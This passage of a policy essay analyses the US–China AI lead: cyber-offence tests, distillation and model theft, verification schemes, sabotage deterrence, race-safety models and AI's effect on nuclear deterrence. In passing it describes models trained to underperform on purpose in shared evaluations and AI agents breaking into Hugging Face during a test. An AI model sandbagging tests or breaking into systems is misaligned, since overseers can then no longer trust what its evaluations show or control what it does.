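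Ten attempts are too few to measure the gap precisely. A model with a true success rate of 40 per cent has about a 5 per cent chance of succeeding at most once in ten attempts, and about the same chance of succeeding at least seven times. The other results make it very likely that the American models were better, but the size of their advantage is less certain.

A bigger problem is that the simulated network had no security staff or defensive software. The attacker faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and the designers had made sure there was a way through. Suppose a model completes the simulated attack 70 per cent of the time, and that on a real network each of the 32 steps carries a 5 per cent chance that defenders would notice and stop it. The chance of avoiding detection would be 0.95 to the 32nd power, or about 19 per cent, so the overall chance of success would be about 14 per cent.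 If the risk at each step were only 1 per cent, the overall chance would be about 51 per cent. To know which figure applies, the attacker would need to know the rival's defences, which no simulation can reveal.

Defences also affect how much an attacker gains from a better model. In AISI's tests, a long run with Claude Opus 4.5 cost about $85 and one with DeepSeek V4 Pro about $1.19, so an attacker could make 71 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude. If a model has a 10 per cent chance of success on each independent attempt, it has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 22 attempts. Repeated attempts could therefore make up for much of the American lead on an undefended network, but on a defended one the first failure might alert the defenders and cause later attempts to fail.

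A state could find out more by breaking into its rival's networks, but it could lose its hacking advantage by using it. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) examines many propositions that other scholars have made about cyber conflict, including that capabilities are short-lived and have effects that are hard to predict, that advantage comes from using them rather than possessing them, and that superiority is fleeting. These are plausible because most attacks depend on a flaw in the target's software. The attacker often can't be sure the flaw is still there without trying to exploit it, and defenders who notice the attempt learn what to fix.

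Suppose a state has found 100 secret flaws in its rival's systems, and the rival fixes 5 per cent of those remaining each month. After a year, 54 are left. If AI helps the rival fix 20 per cent a month, only 7 are left. The attacker's AI would meanwhile be finding new flaws, so the advantage depends on which side works faster. Lohn found no single answer to whether AI will favour attackers or defenders overall.

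AISI regards the gap between open and closed models as time for defenders to prepare. But American and Chinese organisations use some of the same software. If an American company uses the best model to find and fix a flaw in that software, Chinese users who install the fix are protected too, and American spies can no longer exploit the flaw against them. Using the American lead for defence would therefore reduce the country's advantage in attack.

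A decisive attack would also have to do much more than take over a company. It would have to disable the rival's nuclear forces, or the networks that command them, all at nearly the same time. An attacker could not rehearse this without risking discovery, and success against a thousand ordinary networks would be weak evidence that it would work.

### Theft, imitation and the length of the lead

A rival can use distillation to shorten an AI lead without doing the same research. The rival asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. On 8 September 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said that Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from advanced American models through distillation. Several leading Chinese companies deny that distillation explains their progress.

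American companies can make distillation harder by blocking suspicious customers and hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning, but they cannot prevent it while they sell access to the model. They could keep the model to themselves, but they would lose revenue, and outsiders would find the American lead harder to measure because the best American model would be missing from public comparisons.

Theft of the model itself would be worse. A trained model is a set of files, and a thief who copies them leaves the originals in place. The United States might still believe it was several months ahead when China already had the same model, just as the US Navy kept relying on its submarine tracking while John Walker was selling its secrets. The United States would still have more chips, and by Segal's figures it could run about five times as many copies of the model as China if both countries used the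 same share of their chips.

Forecasters disagree on whether the lead is growing or shrinking. On 5 October 2026 Lea wrote that the gap in LiveBench scores had fallen to a record low, from 15 per cent earlier in the year, and that this cast further doubt on whether American supremacy would last. In late November Tom's Hardware reported that the gap might be widening to nine months, because American companies had improved their defences against distillation and the Commerce Department had restricted the renting of chips to Chinese companies. By then the best American model scored 65 on a widely used index and the best Chinese one 47. A recent change in the index's methods had lowered Chinese scores somewhat, so not all of this difference was due to better American models.

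### From a better model to a stronger army

The Cipher Brief argues that a lead of a few months is effectively meaningless to the military, because armed forces need years to absorb AI and turn it into an advantage on the battlefield. The delay matters, but it does not by itself make the lead meaningless. If China were seven months behind and both armies needed three years to put a new model to use, the American army would still be ready seven months before the Chinese one. But if the Chinese army needed only two years, it would be ready five months before the American army, despite starting later with a model of the same quality. The United States therefore needs to know how quickly each army can absorb AI, which none of the tests of models measures.

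Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that the Pentagon's main difficulty is turning prototypes into systems that people trust in operations. Military AI needs clean data, secure computers, clear authority and connections to older equipment not designed for AI. The Pentagon can use OpenAI's models only through the cloud, so it cannot build them into weapons or sensors, and an enemy would try to cut the connection early in a war.

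China may find it easier to adopt AI for military use, because for a decade it has had a policy of moving civilian technology quickly into its armed forces. The Cipher Brief claims that China could put its technology companies to work for its military "tomorrow", but its main example is DeepSeek's role in modernising military healthcare, which is far from combat. Ordering companies to cooperate does not ensure that soldiers will use their systems well, and outsiders have less evidence about Chinese soldiers than about Chinese models.

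Some uses of AI do not take years to adopt. American forces were already using Anthropic's Claude to support operations in Iran when the Pentagon fell out with the company, and Perez says AI is in regular use for intelligence and planning. Hacking may be the fastest use to adopt, because the weapon and the target are both software and a government can start using a new model almost at once. A lead in hacking is also likely to fade sooner than a lead in other uses.

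## Proposals to make an AI lead visible to rivals

The United States and China can each test the AI models that the other country's companies release, but they have to guess at the rest. They could learn more by agreeing to inspect each other's data centres, exchange training records or run the same tests. These would be forms of verification, which means establishing a claim with evidence that does not depend on the claimant's word. Verification might reassure a government that its rival's lead is smaller than it feared, but it might also confirm that the lead is large and growing, which would give the government a reason to act while it still can.

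### Why AI is harder to verify than missiles

In 1961 American analysts could recognise Soviet missile sites from above because the sites resembled the launch pads at the Soviet test range. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that inspectors have no such help with AI. Their chapter appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND on the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of tasks. Nuclear technology has few uses, and outsiders can observe much of its infrastructure, but the civilian and military uses of AI are closely integrated and often work in the same way. A model that finds software flaws for its owner to fix can also find flaws for its owner to exploit.

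An inspector would therefore have to look very closely to learn what a model is for, and would see military and commercial secrets while doing so. Inspectors can count missiles without learning how to build them, but someone who has studied a model's code, training data and internal settings may know enough to reproduce it. Vaynman and Volpe say that this combination of close inspection and exposed secrets puts AI in a "dead zone" for arms control.

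They propose that governments stop trying to control AI in general and focus on making military AI recognisable. A group of leading states and companies, which they call an "AI cartel", would agree on standards such as watermarks that others can check, separate hardware, or particular safety protocols. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, since governments might pay more for systems that met the standards, shut other suppliers out of valuable markets, and help with the cost of complying.

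The cartel might prevent some dangerous misunderstandings, for example by using a watermark to show that a drone was under civilian control. It would do less to reveal a lead, because a label shows what a system is for but not how good it is, and a state planning a surprise would leave its best system unlabelled. Labels are least useful where the threat is hacking, because a state could use a civilian model against its rival almost immediately.

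### What each signal would prove

Governments could also look for signs of AI development itself. Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the RAND collection, suggests tracking compute, auditing hardware and measuring the energy that data centres use. Companies could add training records and test results. Each would provide evidence about a different aspect of who is ahead.

A register of advanced chips would limit how much compute a rival could be hiding. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recommends monitoring shipments, keeping inventories and adding features to chips that report their location. These measures are mainly meant to keep chips away from terrorists and small hostile states, but two great powers could use them on each other. Suppose a state has bought two million chips and inspectors can find 95 per cent of them. The missing 100,000 would be enough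 for a very large secret project, drawing 150 to 200 megawatts at 1.5 to 2 kilowatts each. The register would also miss chips that the state had made itself and never declared.

Even a complete register would give only a rough limit on what the rival could build, because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given model by two-thirds each year. A secret project with a tenth of the chips could then match today's best model in about two years. If its researchers found a method ten times as efficient, they could match it now, without any change in the register.

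Power lines, cooling equipment and waste heat are harder to conceal than chips, and satellites can observe some of them without the rival's permission. These signs show that a large data centre exists and roughly how heavily it is being used. They reveal much less about what it is computing, since a centre training a new model may look from outside like one serving millions of customers. A rival could also keep its chips busy with useless calculations to hide the start of real training.

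Training records could reveal more. A developer could save copies of a model at intervals during training and let inspectors repeat randomly chosen stretches to check that each copy leads to the next. If 5 per cent of the stretches were false, checking 60 would expose at least one of them about 95 per cent of the time. Passing this check would be strong evidence that the model was trained as claimed, but would not show that the developer had no other model, which is what a worried rival most wants to know. The inspectors would also need access to the training data and methods, or a machine that both sides trusted to do the checking.

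Shared evaluations, in which both sides run the same tests under agreed conditions, come closest to measuring the lead directly. But a score shows only that a state has a model at least that good. The state could withhold a better one, or train a model to do badly on purpose. If one state's model scores 80 and the other's scores 70, the second state may be behind, or it may be hiding a model that would score 90.

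A state can prove that it is strong much more easily than it can prove that it is weak. But to establish that it has a lead, it needs a lower limit on its own ability and an upper limit on its rival's. Tests can supply the lower limit. The upper limit would require a thorough search of the rival's chips, data centres and laboratories, and even then it would depend on a guess about how efficiently the rival uses its chips.

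### Transparency and security

If both governments would rather avoid a race, they may seem to have a good reason to let inspectors in. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence would defeat its own purpose. A state that races because superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage has to accept that its rival can make the same inference and may go to war to stop it from gaining that advantage. They describe the result as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers that both hold back but will do so only if it trusts the other to do the same.

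How much a state must trust its rival before holding back depends on how much it would lose if the rival cheated. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 10 to a state, racing is worth 4 whatever the rival does, and holding back while the rival secretly races is worth −90. Restraint is better only if the state is more than 94 per cent confident that the rival is holding back too, since 0.94 × 10 − 0.06 × 90 = 4. A chip register that misses 5 per cent of the chips, or records that cover only the models a developer admits to, might not give it that much confidence.

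More intrusive inspection would make an AI lead more visible to rivals, but it would also make the inspected state less secure. A list of every large data centre would help inspectors, but it would also help an enemy planning to bomb those centres. Access to a developer's computers could help a spy steal the model, which would eliminate the lead the inspection was meant to measure. Miles Brundage, who also wrote for the RAND collection, thinks that leading AI companies are already far from ready to stop sophisticated state attackers.

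The trade-off is worse for the leading state, because it has more secrets to lose. The state that is behind has a different reason to refuse an inspection, since it would reveal how weak that state is. Khrushchev benefited for several years from American uncertainty about his missiles and would have gained nothing from letting Americans count them. Better technology might ease the problem for both states. If a sealed device could confirm that a training run stayed below an agreed size and reveal nothing else, the leading state would risk less by accepting it. But both sides would have to trust the device, and each would suspect the other of tampering with it.

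### Whether visibility would calm rivals

Kreps thinks the most dangerous time will be just before AGI arrives, when states know something powerful is coming but can't tell how close their rivals are. She draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis's account of the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe. States that can't tell defensive preparations from offensive ones assume the worst and may decide to strike before their position deteriorates. Her example is the period from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union led to repeated crises.

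From this she concludes that a faster and more open race could be safer than a slow and secret one. It would be enough, without public inspections, for governments and rival companies to see published evaluations, the scale of training and other signs of progress, and adjust their expectations. AGI itself might then help by forecasting how a blockade or a set of sanctions would escalate and giving both sides similar expectations. She acknowledges that a state that reveals its progress to a secretive rival may put itself at a disadvantage, and that China in particular might see an advantage in secrecy. She therefore proposes proceeding in small steps that each side can check.

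The history of those years only partly supports her. Uncertainty did encourage the United States to build far more bombers than it needed. But Kaysen worked out his plan for a first strike in September 1961, as uncertainty about Soviet missiles was clearing, and the plan was conceivable because the Soviets had so few. The Cuban crisis came a year after the United States had told the Soviet Union that it knew it was ahead. The discovery calmed the Americans who had feared a missile gap, but it may have alarmed the Soviet government.

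Brundage disagrees with Kreps about speed. He expects competition to lead companies and countries to take risks with safety and security, and he thinks this has already begun. Two years before he wrote, companies sometimes kept a finished model for many months before releasing it. By 2025 they typically reported between a few days and a few weeks of outside testing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all written into their policies that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did. He acknowledges that more experience with testing may explain some of the change in timing, but he does not think it explains all of it.

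Kreps and Brundage disagree partly about dates. Kreps puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away, so a faster race could remove many years of ambiguity. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is right, the ambiguous period will be short anyway, and a faster race would shorten it only a little while leaving less time for safety work.

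Kreps recommends speed and openness together, but they are also separate choices. A company in a close race has more reason to hide its methods than one that is years ahead. Brundage wants verification too, but to enforce common safety standards so that nobody gains by neglecting them. Inspectors might not need to know who is ahead for that, only whether each side had done the required tests and protected its models from theft.

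### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for dominance, so that none attempts one. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If one state made an aggressive bid to control superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin with covert operations that degraded the training of a model, and in an extreme case might attack data centres with missiles or bombs.

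*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rivals would fear a state's bid for superintelligence whether it succeeded or failed. A state that built and controlled superintelligence could threaten the survival of every other state, while one that lost control of it might endanger all of them, including itself. The paper also argues that sabotaging such a bid is fairly easy and that deterrence through the threat of sabotage already exists. To keep this deterrence stable, it recommends that states make clear how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see into them.

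The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weakest on timing. A nuclear state can retaliate after warheads have exploded on its territory, so it does not have to know whether its rival is about to gain an advantage. A state that relies on sabotage has to act before the rival succeeds, so it must recognise a bid for dominance while it is still under way. Hendrycks and colleagues imply that knowing when to attack is harder than knowing how, since they list the surveillance of rival AI projects among the open-ended problems that no technical fix will solve, but class preparing cyberattacks on data centres as a manageable technical task.

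Suppose a project will give its owner dominance six months after rivals could first detect signs of the project. A rival that needs three months to collect and interpret the evidence, one to decide and one to prepare the sabotage has a month to spare. If AI systems speed up research so that the project takes only three months, it succeeds before the rival can decide what to do. The speed of progress near the end therefore matters more to this scheme than the size of the lead today.

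The signs could also be misleading. Suppose that one large training project in 20 is a bid for dominance. Suppose also that suspicious signs appear in 90 per cent of the real bids and 20 per cent of the ordinary projects. When the signs appear, the chance that the project is a real bid is

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 0.19

A state that sabotaged every suspicious project would attack an ordinary one about four times out of five. If it waited for more certain signs, it would miss more of the real bids. If civilian and military AI are as hard to distinguish as Vaynman and Volpe believe, spies could improve these odds only by getting inside the project.

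Success is uncertain as well. Sabotage may only delay a project, because the leading state can then disperse its chips, improve its security and continue. It can also retaliate. Karl Mueller, in another chapter of the RAND collection, points out that the victim of a bombing would know what had happened, but that cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations might stay hidden. This makes it difficult to deter an attack by threatening to punish the attacker. Covert sabotage could also lead the leading state to underestimate how close it was to succeeding. If a training run fails, its engineers may not be able to tell whether an enemy interfered or the method was no good.

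James Fearon, whose account of private information and war appears earlier, raises a more basic objection. In his chapter of the RAND collection, he argues that AGI will not allow a state to disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival. If so, a trailing state with nuclear weapons has much less to fear from the leader's AI, and less reason to risk war by attacking the leader's data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI might let a state avoid nuclear retaliation, for example by revealing where submarines are or making missile defences work.

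Mueller explains that the danger does not depend on which of them is right, because stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology. If a government thinks that its rival will soon be able to disarm it, it may attack, even if the rival could never have done so and never believed it could.

Mueller describes three ways for a leading state to avoid a preventive attack. It can protect its data centres so well that an attack seems likely to fail, threaten to retaliate, or offer the rival something that makes peace more attractive. Each affects what the rival can see. Hiding and hardening the data centres makes an attack more difficult but may convince the rival that the project is a bid for dominance. Giving the rival more information may calm it, but if it remains afraid, the information also makes an attack easier. Sharing the technology would give the rival less reason to be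 afraid, but the leading state would give up its lead.

The scheme also gives a leading state two opposite incentives. If its rivals can deter it only when they see its progress, it may hide that progress and hope to finish before they notice. But if its rivals overestimate its progress, it will want to show them the truth, and they will have good reason not to believe it, because a state close to dominance would also claim to be far from it.

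### When knowing who is ahead makes a race more dangerous

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman described another way in which information could be harmful in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams are racing to build the first advanced AI. Team i has a capability cᵢ, which chance has set somewhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. It then chooses a safety level sᵢ between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest value of

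cᵢ − sᵢ

The winner's AI is safe with probability sᵢ and otherwise causes a disaster that ruins everyone. A team values winning safely at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues compared three conditions. The teams may know nobody's capability, including their own. They may each know only their own. Or they may all know everyone's. With two teams, the leading team settles on these safety levels, up to a maximum of 1:

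| What the teams know | Safety level of the leading team |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | μ / (2e) |
| Only their own | c₁ / (1 + e) |
| Both | (c₁ − c₂) / e |

The last line is the easiest to derive. Suppose that e is 1 and the teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, its score is 1.0. The follower will then beat it by choosing a safety level just under 0.2, because an almost 20 per cent chance of winning safely is better than no chance. The leader can prevent this only by cutting its safety level to 0.3, which raises its score to 1.2, the most the follower could score even with no safety at all. The leader therefore wins, with a 70 per cent chance of disaster.

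If each team knows only its own capability, the leader in this example can't see how close behind its rival is. It chooses a safety level of 0.75, which leaves a 25 per cent chance of disaster. If neither team knows its own or its rival's capability and μ is 2, both choose full safety, and each has an even chance of winning. A team that cut its safety level to 0.9 would win about 55 per cent of the time, but only 90 per cent of those victories would be safe, so its chance of a safe victory would fall from 50 to 49.4 per cent.

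The table gives the chance of disaster for this close race, for an uneven race between capabilities of 1.8 and 0.3, and on average over all the races that chance could produce:

| What the teams know | Close race | Uneven race | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 25% | 10% | 33% |
| Both | 70% | 0% | 42% |

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own capabilities and one another's. The averages in this example are consistent with that conclusion, but in the two races the effect depends on the size of the lead. A leader that can see it is far ahead can be completely safe without losing its lead, but if it sees a rival just behind, it cuts its safety work to the minimum that keeps it in front. Most estimates in 2026 put the American lead over China at less than a year, which looks more like the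 close race.

The result also depends on how hostile the teams are and how much capability matters. If μ and e are both 0.5, the average chance of disaster is 50 per cent when the teams know nothing, 78 per cent when each knows only its own capability, and 67 per cent when they know everything. Ignorance is still safest, but states can't choose it, because every developer tests its own models. They can only choose whether to share what they know with rivals, and at these values sharing reduces the danger. With less enmity, the follower is less willing to risk a disaster to win, so the leader needs to give up less safety to stay ahead.

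The model leaves out two things that states could do with the information. Two governments that knew they were nearly level might agree on safety standards, because neither could expect to win easily. Or the follower could attack. The uneven race is perfectly safe in the model because the follower has no choice but to accept defeat, but Hendrycks and colleagues think that a state in that position would sabotage the leader. Whether a large visible lead is the safest situation or the most dangerous therefore depends on what the follower expects the winner to do to it.

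### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China agreed in the autumn of 2026 to set up a new official dialogue on AI. On 25 September, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a separate channel for communicating about incidents. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The Chinese statement is almost identical to the American one but calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

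The part of the American agenda closest to verification is a plan to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described it in a speech in November, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). If both countries used the same methods, their results would be easier to compare. But a government can explain how it tests models without revealing the results, and China's public summary of the dialogue did not mention testing.

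As of 17 November, neither government had said who would staff the incident channel, which incidents they would have to report or what should happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents. He thought one likely reason for a warning would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country.

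Such a warning could prevent a rival government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but the rival would also learn something about the sender's strength. In July, hundreds of agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. A government that honestly reported a similar accident would disclose what its unreleased models could do, so it might be tempted to delay the report or leave out the most important details.

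Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said that the two countries should guard against the risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Bessent said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, which he considered a major achievement of the trip. The agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

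It would be difficult to verify an agreement that only humans may order attacks, because an attack that an officer ordered after glancing at a computer's recommendation would look the same from abroad as one the computer launched by itself. Even if both sides kept the agreement, it would restrict how they use AI without showing which of them has the better AI.

None of these announcements commits either government to count chips, open a data centre or share its test results. Meanwhile, the competition has intensified. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in data centres abroad. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September agreements may be close to the most the two countries can manage for now. In his view, the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch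 up.

AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said in an interview that China was trying to develop its own chips and was "probably many years behind". His government was defending its chip restrictions at the time and had an interest in saying so. Nothing in the dialogue so far would allow China to prove him wrong without revealing what it has.

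## Whether the first state with superintelligence would know it could dominate

Bostrom introduced the idea of a decisive strategic advantage to ask what the first project to build a superintelligence could do with it. Nobody has built one, so arguments about what it could do rest on analogy, calculation and guesswork. The first state to have one would know far more about it than today's writers do, but would still have to decide whether it knew enough to risk a nuclear war.

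### How large a lead would be enough

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the military advantage from superintelligence would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents". He expected billions of automated scientists to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. Better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of mouse-sized drones would sabotage nuclear weapons, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He thought a lead of a couple of years would bring complete dominance, and that a few months might be enough in an intelligence explosion, where AI systems rapidly become more capable by improving AI systems.

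Aschenbrenner's evidence comes from conventional war. He uses the Gulf War to show how much a technological lead of 20 to 30 years matters, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and Biddle's simulations suggest that the coalition's low losses depended heavily on Iraqi mistakes. He also cites an Iranian attack on Israel in which the defenders reportedly stopped 99 per cent of 300 missiles. Israel could survive the remaining three if they carried ordinary explosives, but three nuclear missiles could destroy its main cities. Aschenbrenner concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or how much practical obstacles would slow things down.

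Others doubt that a small lead would be enough. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe AI progress as a series of numbered levels. Progress may be too gradual for any single level to give its owner a decisive advantage over everyone at the level below, though supporters of a race seem to assume that some level would. The owner of level-30 AI might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one only slightly behind. Rivals could also keep the gap small by stealing the leader's model or sabotaging its project. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't regard these points as conclusive, since AI might also help the leader protect itself.

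If reaching a certain level of AI is enough to dominate every state below it, a government could learn most of what it needs to know by testing its own system. If dominance depends on the size of the lead, the government would also have to know its rival's level and how large a lead is enough. It would have no precedent to learn from, because no state has used an AI lead to disarm a nuclear power.

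### An attack that nobody can rehearse

James Fearon's doubts that AGI would let a state disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, apply to superintelligence too, since he uses "AGI" broadly enough to include it. His argument has five steps:

1. To escape retaliation, the attacker must destroy or disable all of the rival's nuclear weapons before the rival can use them, or else stop almost every weapon that the rival launches.
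2. The weapons may be on submarines, trucks and aircraft or in hidden stores. Reaching them all at about the same time takes thousands of uncertain steps by sensors, missiles, software and people.
3. The attack is a single event, and nobody can rehearse it on the real target.
4. Any estimate of its chance of success therefore comes from models and simulations, which rest on simplifications and incomplete information.
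5. AI might improve the models, but without real results to compare them with, it would be very hard to tell whether its forecast was better than earlier ones or highly misleading.

The last step matters most for what a government can know. A state might have a plan that would work, and an AI that had correctly forecast its success, and still have no good reason to believe the forecast. If a commander could carry out the whole attack 299 times without a failure, he could be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than 1 per cent of the time. But he can carry it out only once, and his government has to take the risk before it sees the result.

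Fearon also points to facts that no amount of intelligence could work out in advance. If a general chooses his route of attack by tossing a coin in private, an enemy AI cannot predict the choice, because it lacks the physical information that determines how the coin lands. A nuclear state could likewise choose at random where to send its mobile missiles.

A rival that feared a disarming strike could add unusual weapons, and the attacker would have to rule out each of them. The rival could smuggle small bombs into the attacker's country, or put missile submarines in a large lake such as Baikal, beyond the reach of enemy navies. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences cannot stop. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, suggest that a state might let more officers order a launch, or build a system that launches automatically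 unless someone regularly sends it a code. A desperate state might threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile on its own territory, where interceptors would be useless, hoping the resulting nuclear winter would ruin the attacker too. All these measures would increase the risk of an accidental war.

Fearon's argument is weaker against a superintelligence that could do things nobody has thought of. He grants that highly effective mind control would defeat most of the defences he describes. He compares such speculation to Calvinball, a game in which players invent the rules as they go, and says policy cannot prepare for every power that physics allows. This is a fair criticism of the debate, but it is not evidence that such powers are impossible.

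### What a limit on computing would prove

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues in his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that sensor fusion, one part of the attacker's problem, may be too hard for any computer. Sensor fusion means combining readings from many sensors to work out what is where. But the Arms Control Association's review of the book quotes Rose Gottemoeller, a former American official, who worried that sensors everywhere, paired with big-data analysis, could expose even moving missiles and submarines.

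A simple example shows why fusion is hard. Suppose a satellite photographs 20 similar vehicles, some launchers and the rest decoys, and photographs all 20 again after they have moved. There are about 2.4 billion billion ways to match the vehicles across the two pictures. Known methods can quickly find the best match between two pictures, but no known method is fast in every case for three or more, and the hardest cases get much harder with each extra decoy.

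Fearon gives two versions of Geist's conclusion. In one, the problem may be intractable even for quantum computers. In the other, Geist thinks we can be certain AGI will not solve it. The weaker version is easier to defend. Proofs that a problem is intractable usually concern the hardest cases, and a real rival's forces might be an easy one. The attacker could also change the problem, for instance by following every submarine from the moment it leaves port, or by destroying the decoys along with the launchers. But the rival chooses the decoys and can try to make the case a hard one. Computers can often find approximate answers to intractable problems, but an attacker that must destroy every launcher needs more than an approximate answer.

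Missing information is a separate obstacle. In another review, *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, Karadeniz (2025) traces Geist's argument to the general difficulty of reasoning under uncertainty. If a decoy gives the same readings as a launcher on every sensor the attacker has, a faster computer cannot tell them apart from those readings. But this protects the launcher only until the attacker builds a sensor that can distinguish them, and a superintelligence might be good at inventing one.

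### Sensors and interceptors by the thousand

Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that disarming strikes have been too expensive to be feasible, and that AI could change this by the mid-2030s. If AI did most of the research, design and paperwork, a leading state might build military hardware at a tenth of today's cost. It could fill low orbit with radar satellites that look for submarine wakes, follow the submarines with underwater drones, and put tens of thousands of interceptors in space to stop any missiles that survived the first strike.

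His argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to counter each dollar the other side spends. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defence will go bankrupt first. In his example, AI cuts the price of an interceptor to $100,000, which makes defence cheaper than attack.

But that is a hundredfold fall. He forecasts a tenfold fall, which would make the interceptor cost as much as the missile. His figures for two American launch companies do not show that even a tenfold fall is likely. The companies spent roughly 50 to 70 per cent of their money on research and administration. If AI did all of that work for nothing, their costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach ten, AI would also have to cut their production costs by between two-thirds and four-fifths. Pimpale gives some reason to think it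 could. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out its orientation, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand.

Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* puts the number of space interceptors at about 100,000. The essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors in orbit to reliably destroy one North Korean missile, because it cannot know where the launch will happen and has to cover the whole planet. At that rate, 100,000 interceptors could stop about 60 such missiles launched together from one area, and fewer if the missiles climbed faster. Pimpale's defence could therefore stop the missiles left after a very good first strike, but not a large surviving force.

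Cheap hardware would also let the attacker run more tests. Fearon is right that nobody can rehearse the whole attack, but a state can test many parts of it separately. It can use its new sensors to look for its own submarines and for its rival's, as the US Navy did in the Cold War. It can fire interceptors at its own missiles and decoys. Hundreds of such tests would rule out many causes of failure, but they would not show how the parts would work together in a real attack, or whether the rival's decoys were better than the attacker's copies.

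Some parts are hard to test even separately. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed this in a March 2026 interview for 80,000 Hours. Winter-Levy pointed out that an attacker cannot test malware on a rival's nuclear command network, because the attempt might look like the start of a war. It would have to build a model of the network, which could be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of a closely guarded system. A rival could also alter its own missile tests to corrupt the data used to train an enemy's AI to tell warheads from decoys.

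### Why 95 per cent may not be enough

In the interview, Winter-Levy said that most academics who study deterrence think that even if AI let the United States destroy 90 per cent of Russia's or China's nuclear weapons, the remaining 10 per cent would still be devastating. He said the American government has long taken a different view, called damage limitation, in which losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. He thinks that how much damage is acceptable is a political question rather than a technical one.

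China has about 600 warheads. A strike that destroyed 95 per cent of them would leave 30. If missile defences then had a 95 per cent chance of stopping each of these, independently of the rest, one or two would get through on average, and the chance of stopping all 30 would be only about 21 per cent. Warheads would also tend to survive in groups, since one missile submarine can carry as many as 200. An attacker might therefore destroy 95 per cent of a larger arsenal on average and still have a real chance of missing a whole submarine.

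A leader might accept such odds if they expected the rival to dominate their state otherwise, because how confident a state needs to be before it attacks depends on what it expects to happen if it waits. Damage limitation could also make American threats more believable. But a state that expects to lose cities if it attacks does not have a decisive advantage.

Pimpale makes a reasonable case that a disarming strike could become physically possible, but he doesn't show that the attacker could be sure it would work. Fearon's doubts about forecasting would remain even if sensors and interceptors became cheap, though they would matter much less if the attacker had a huge safety margin. A state with ten times as many interceptors as it expected to need could badly misjudge the number of surviving missiles and still be safe from them, but the extra interceptors wouldn't protect it from a bomb already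 hidden in one of its ports.

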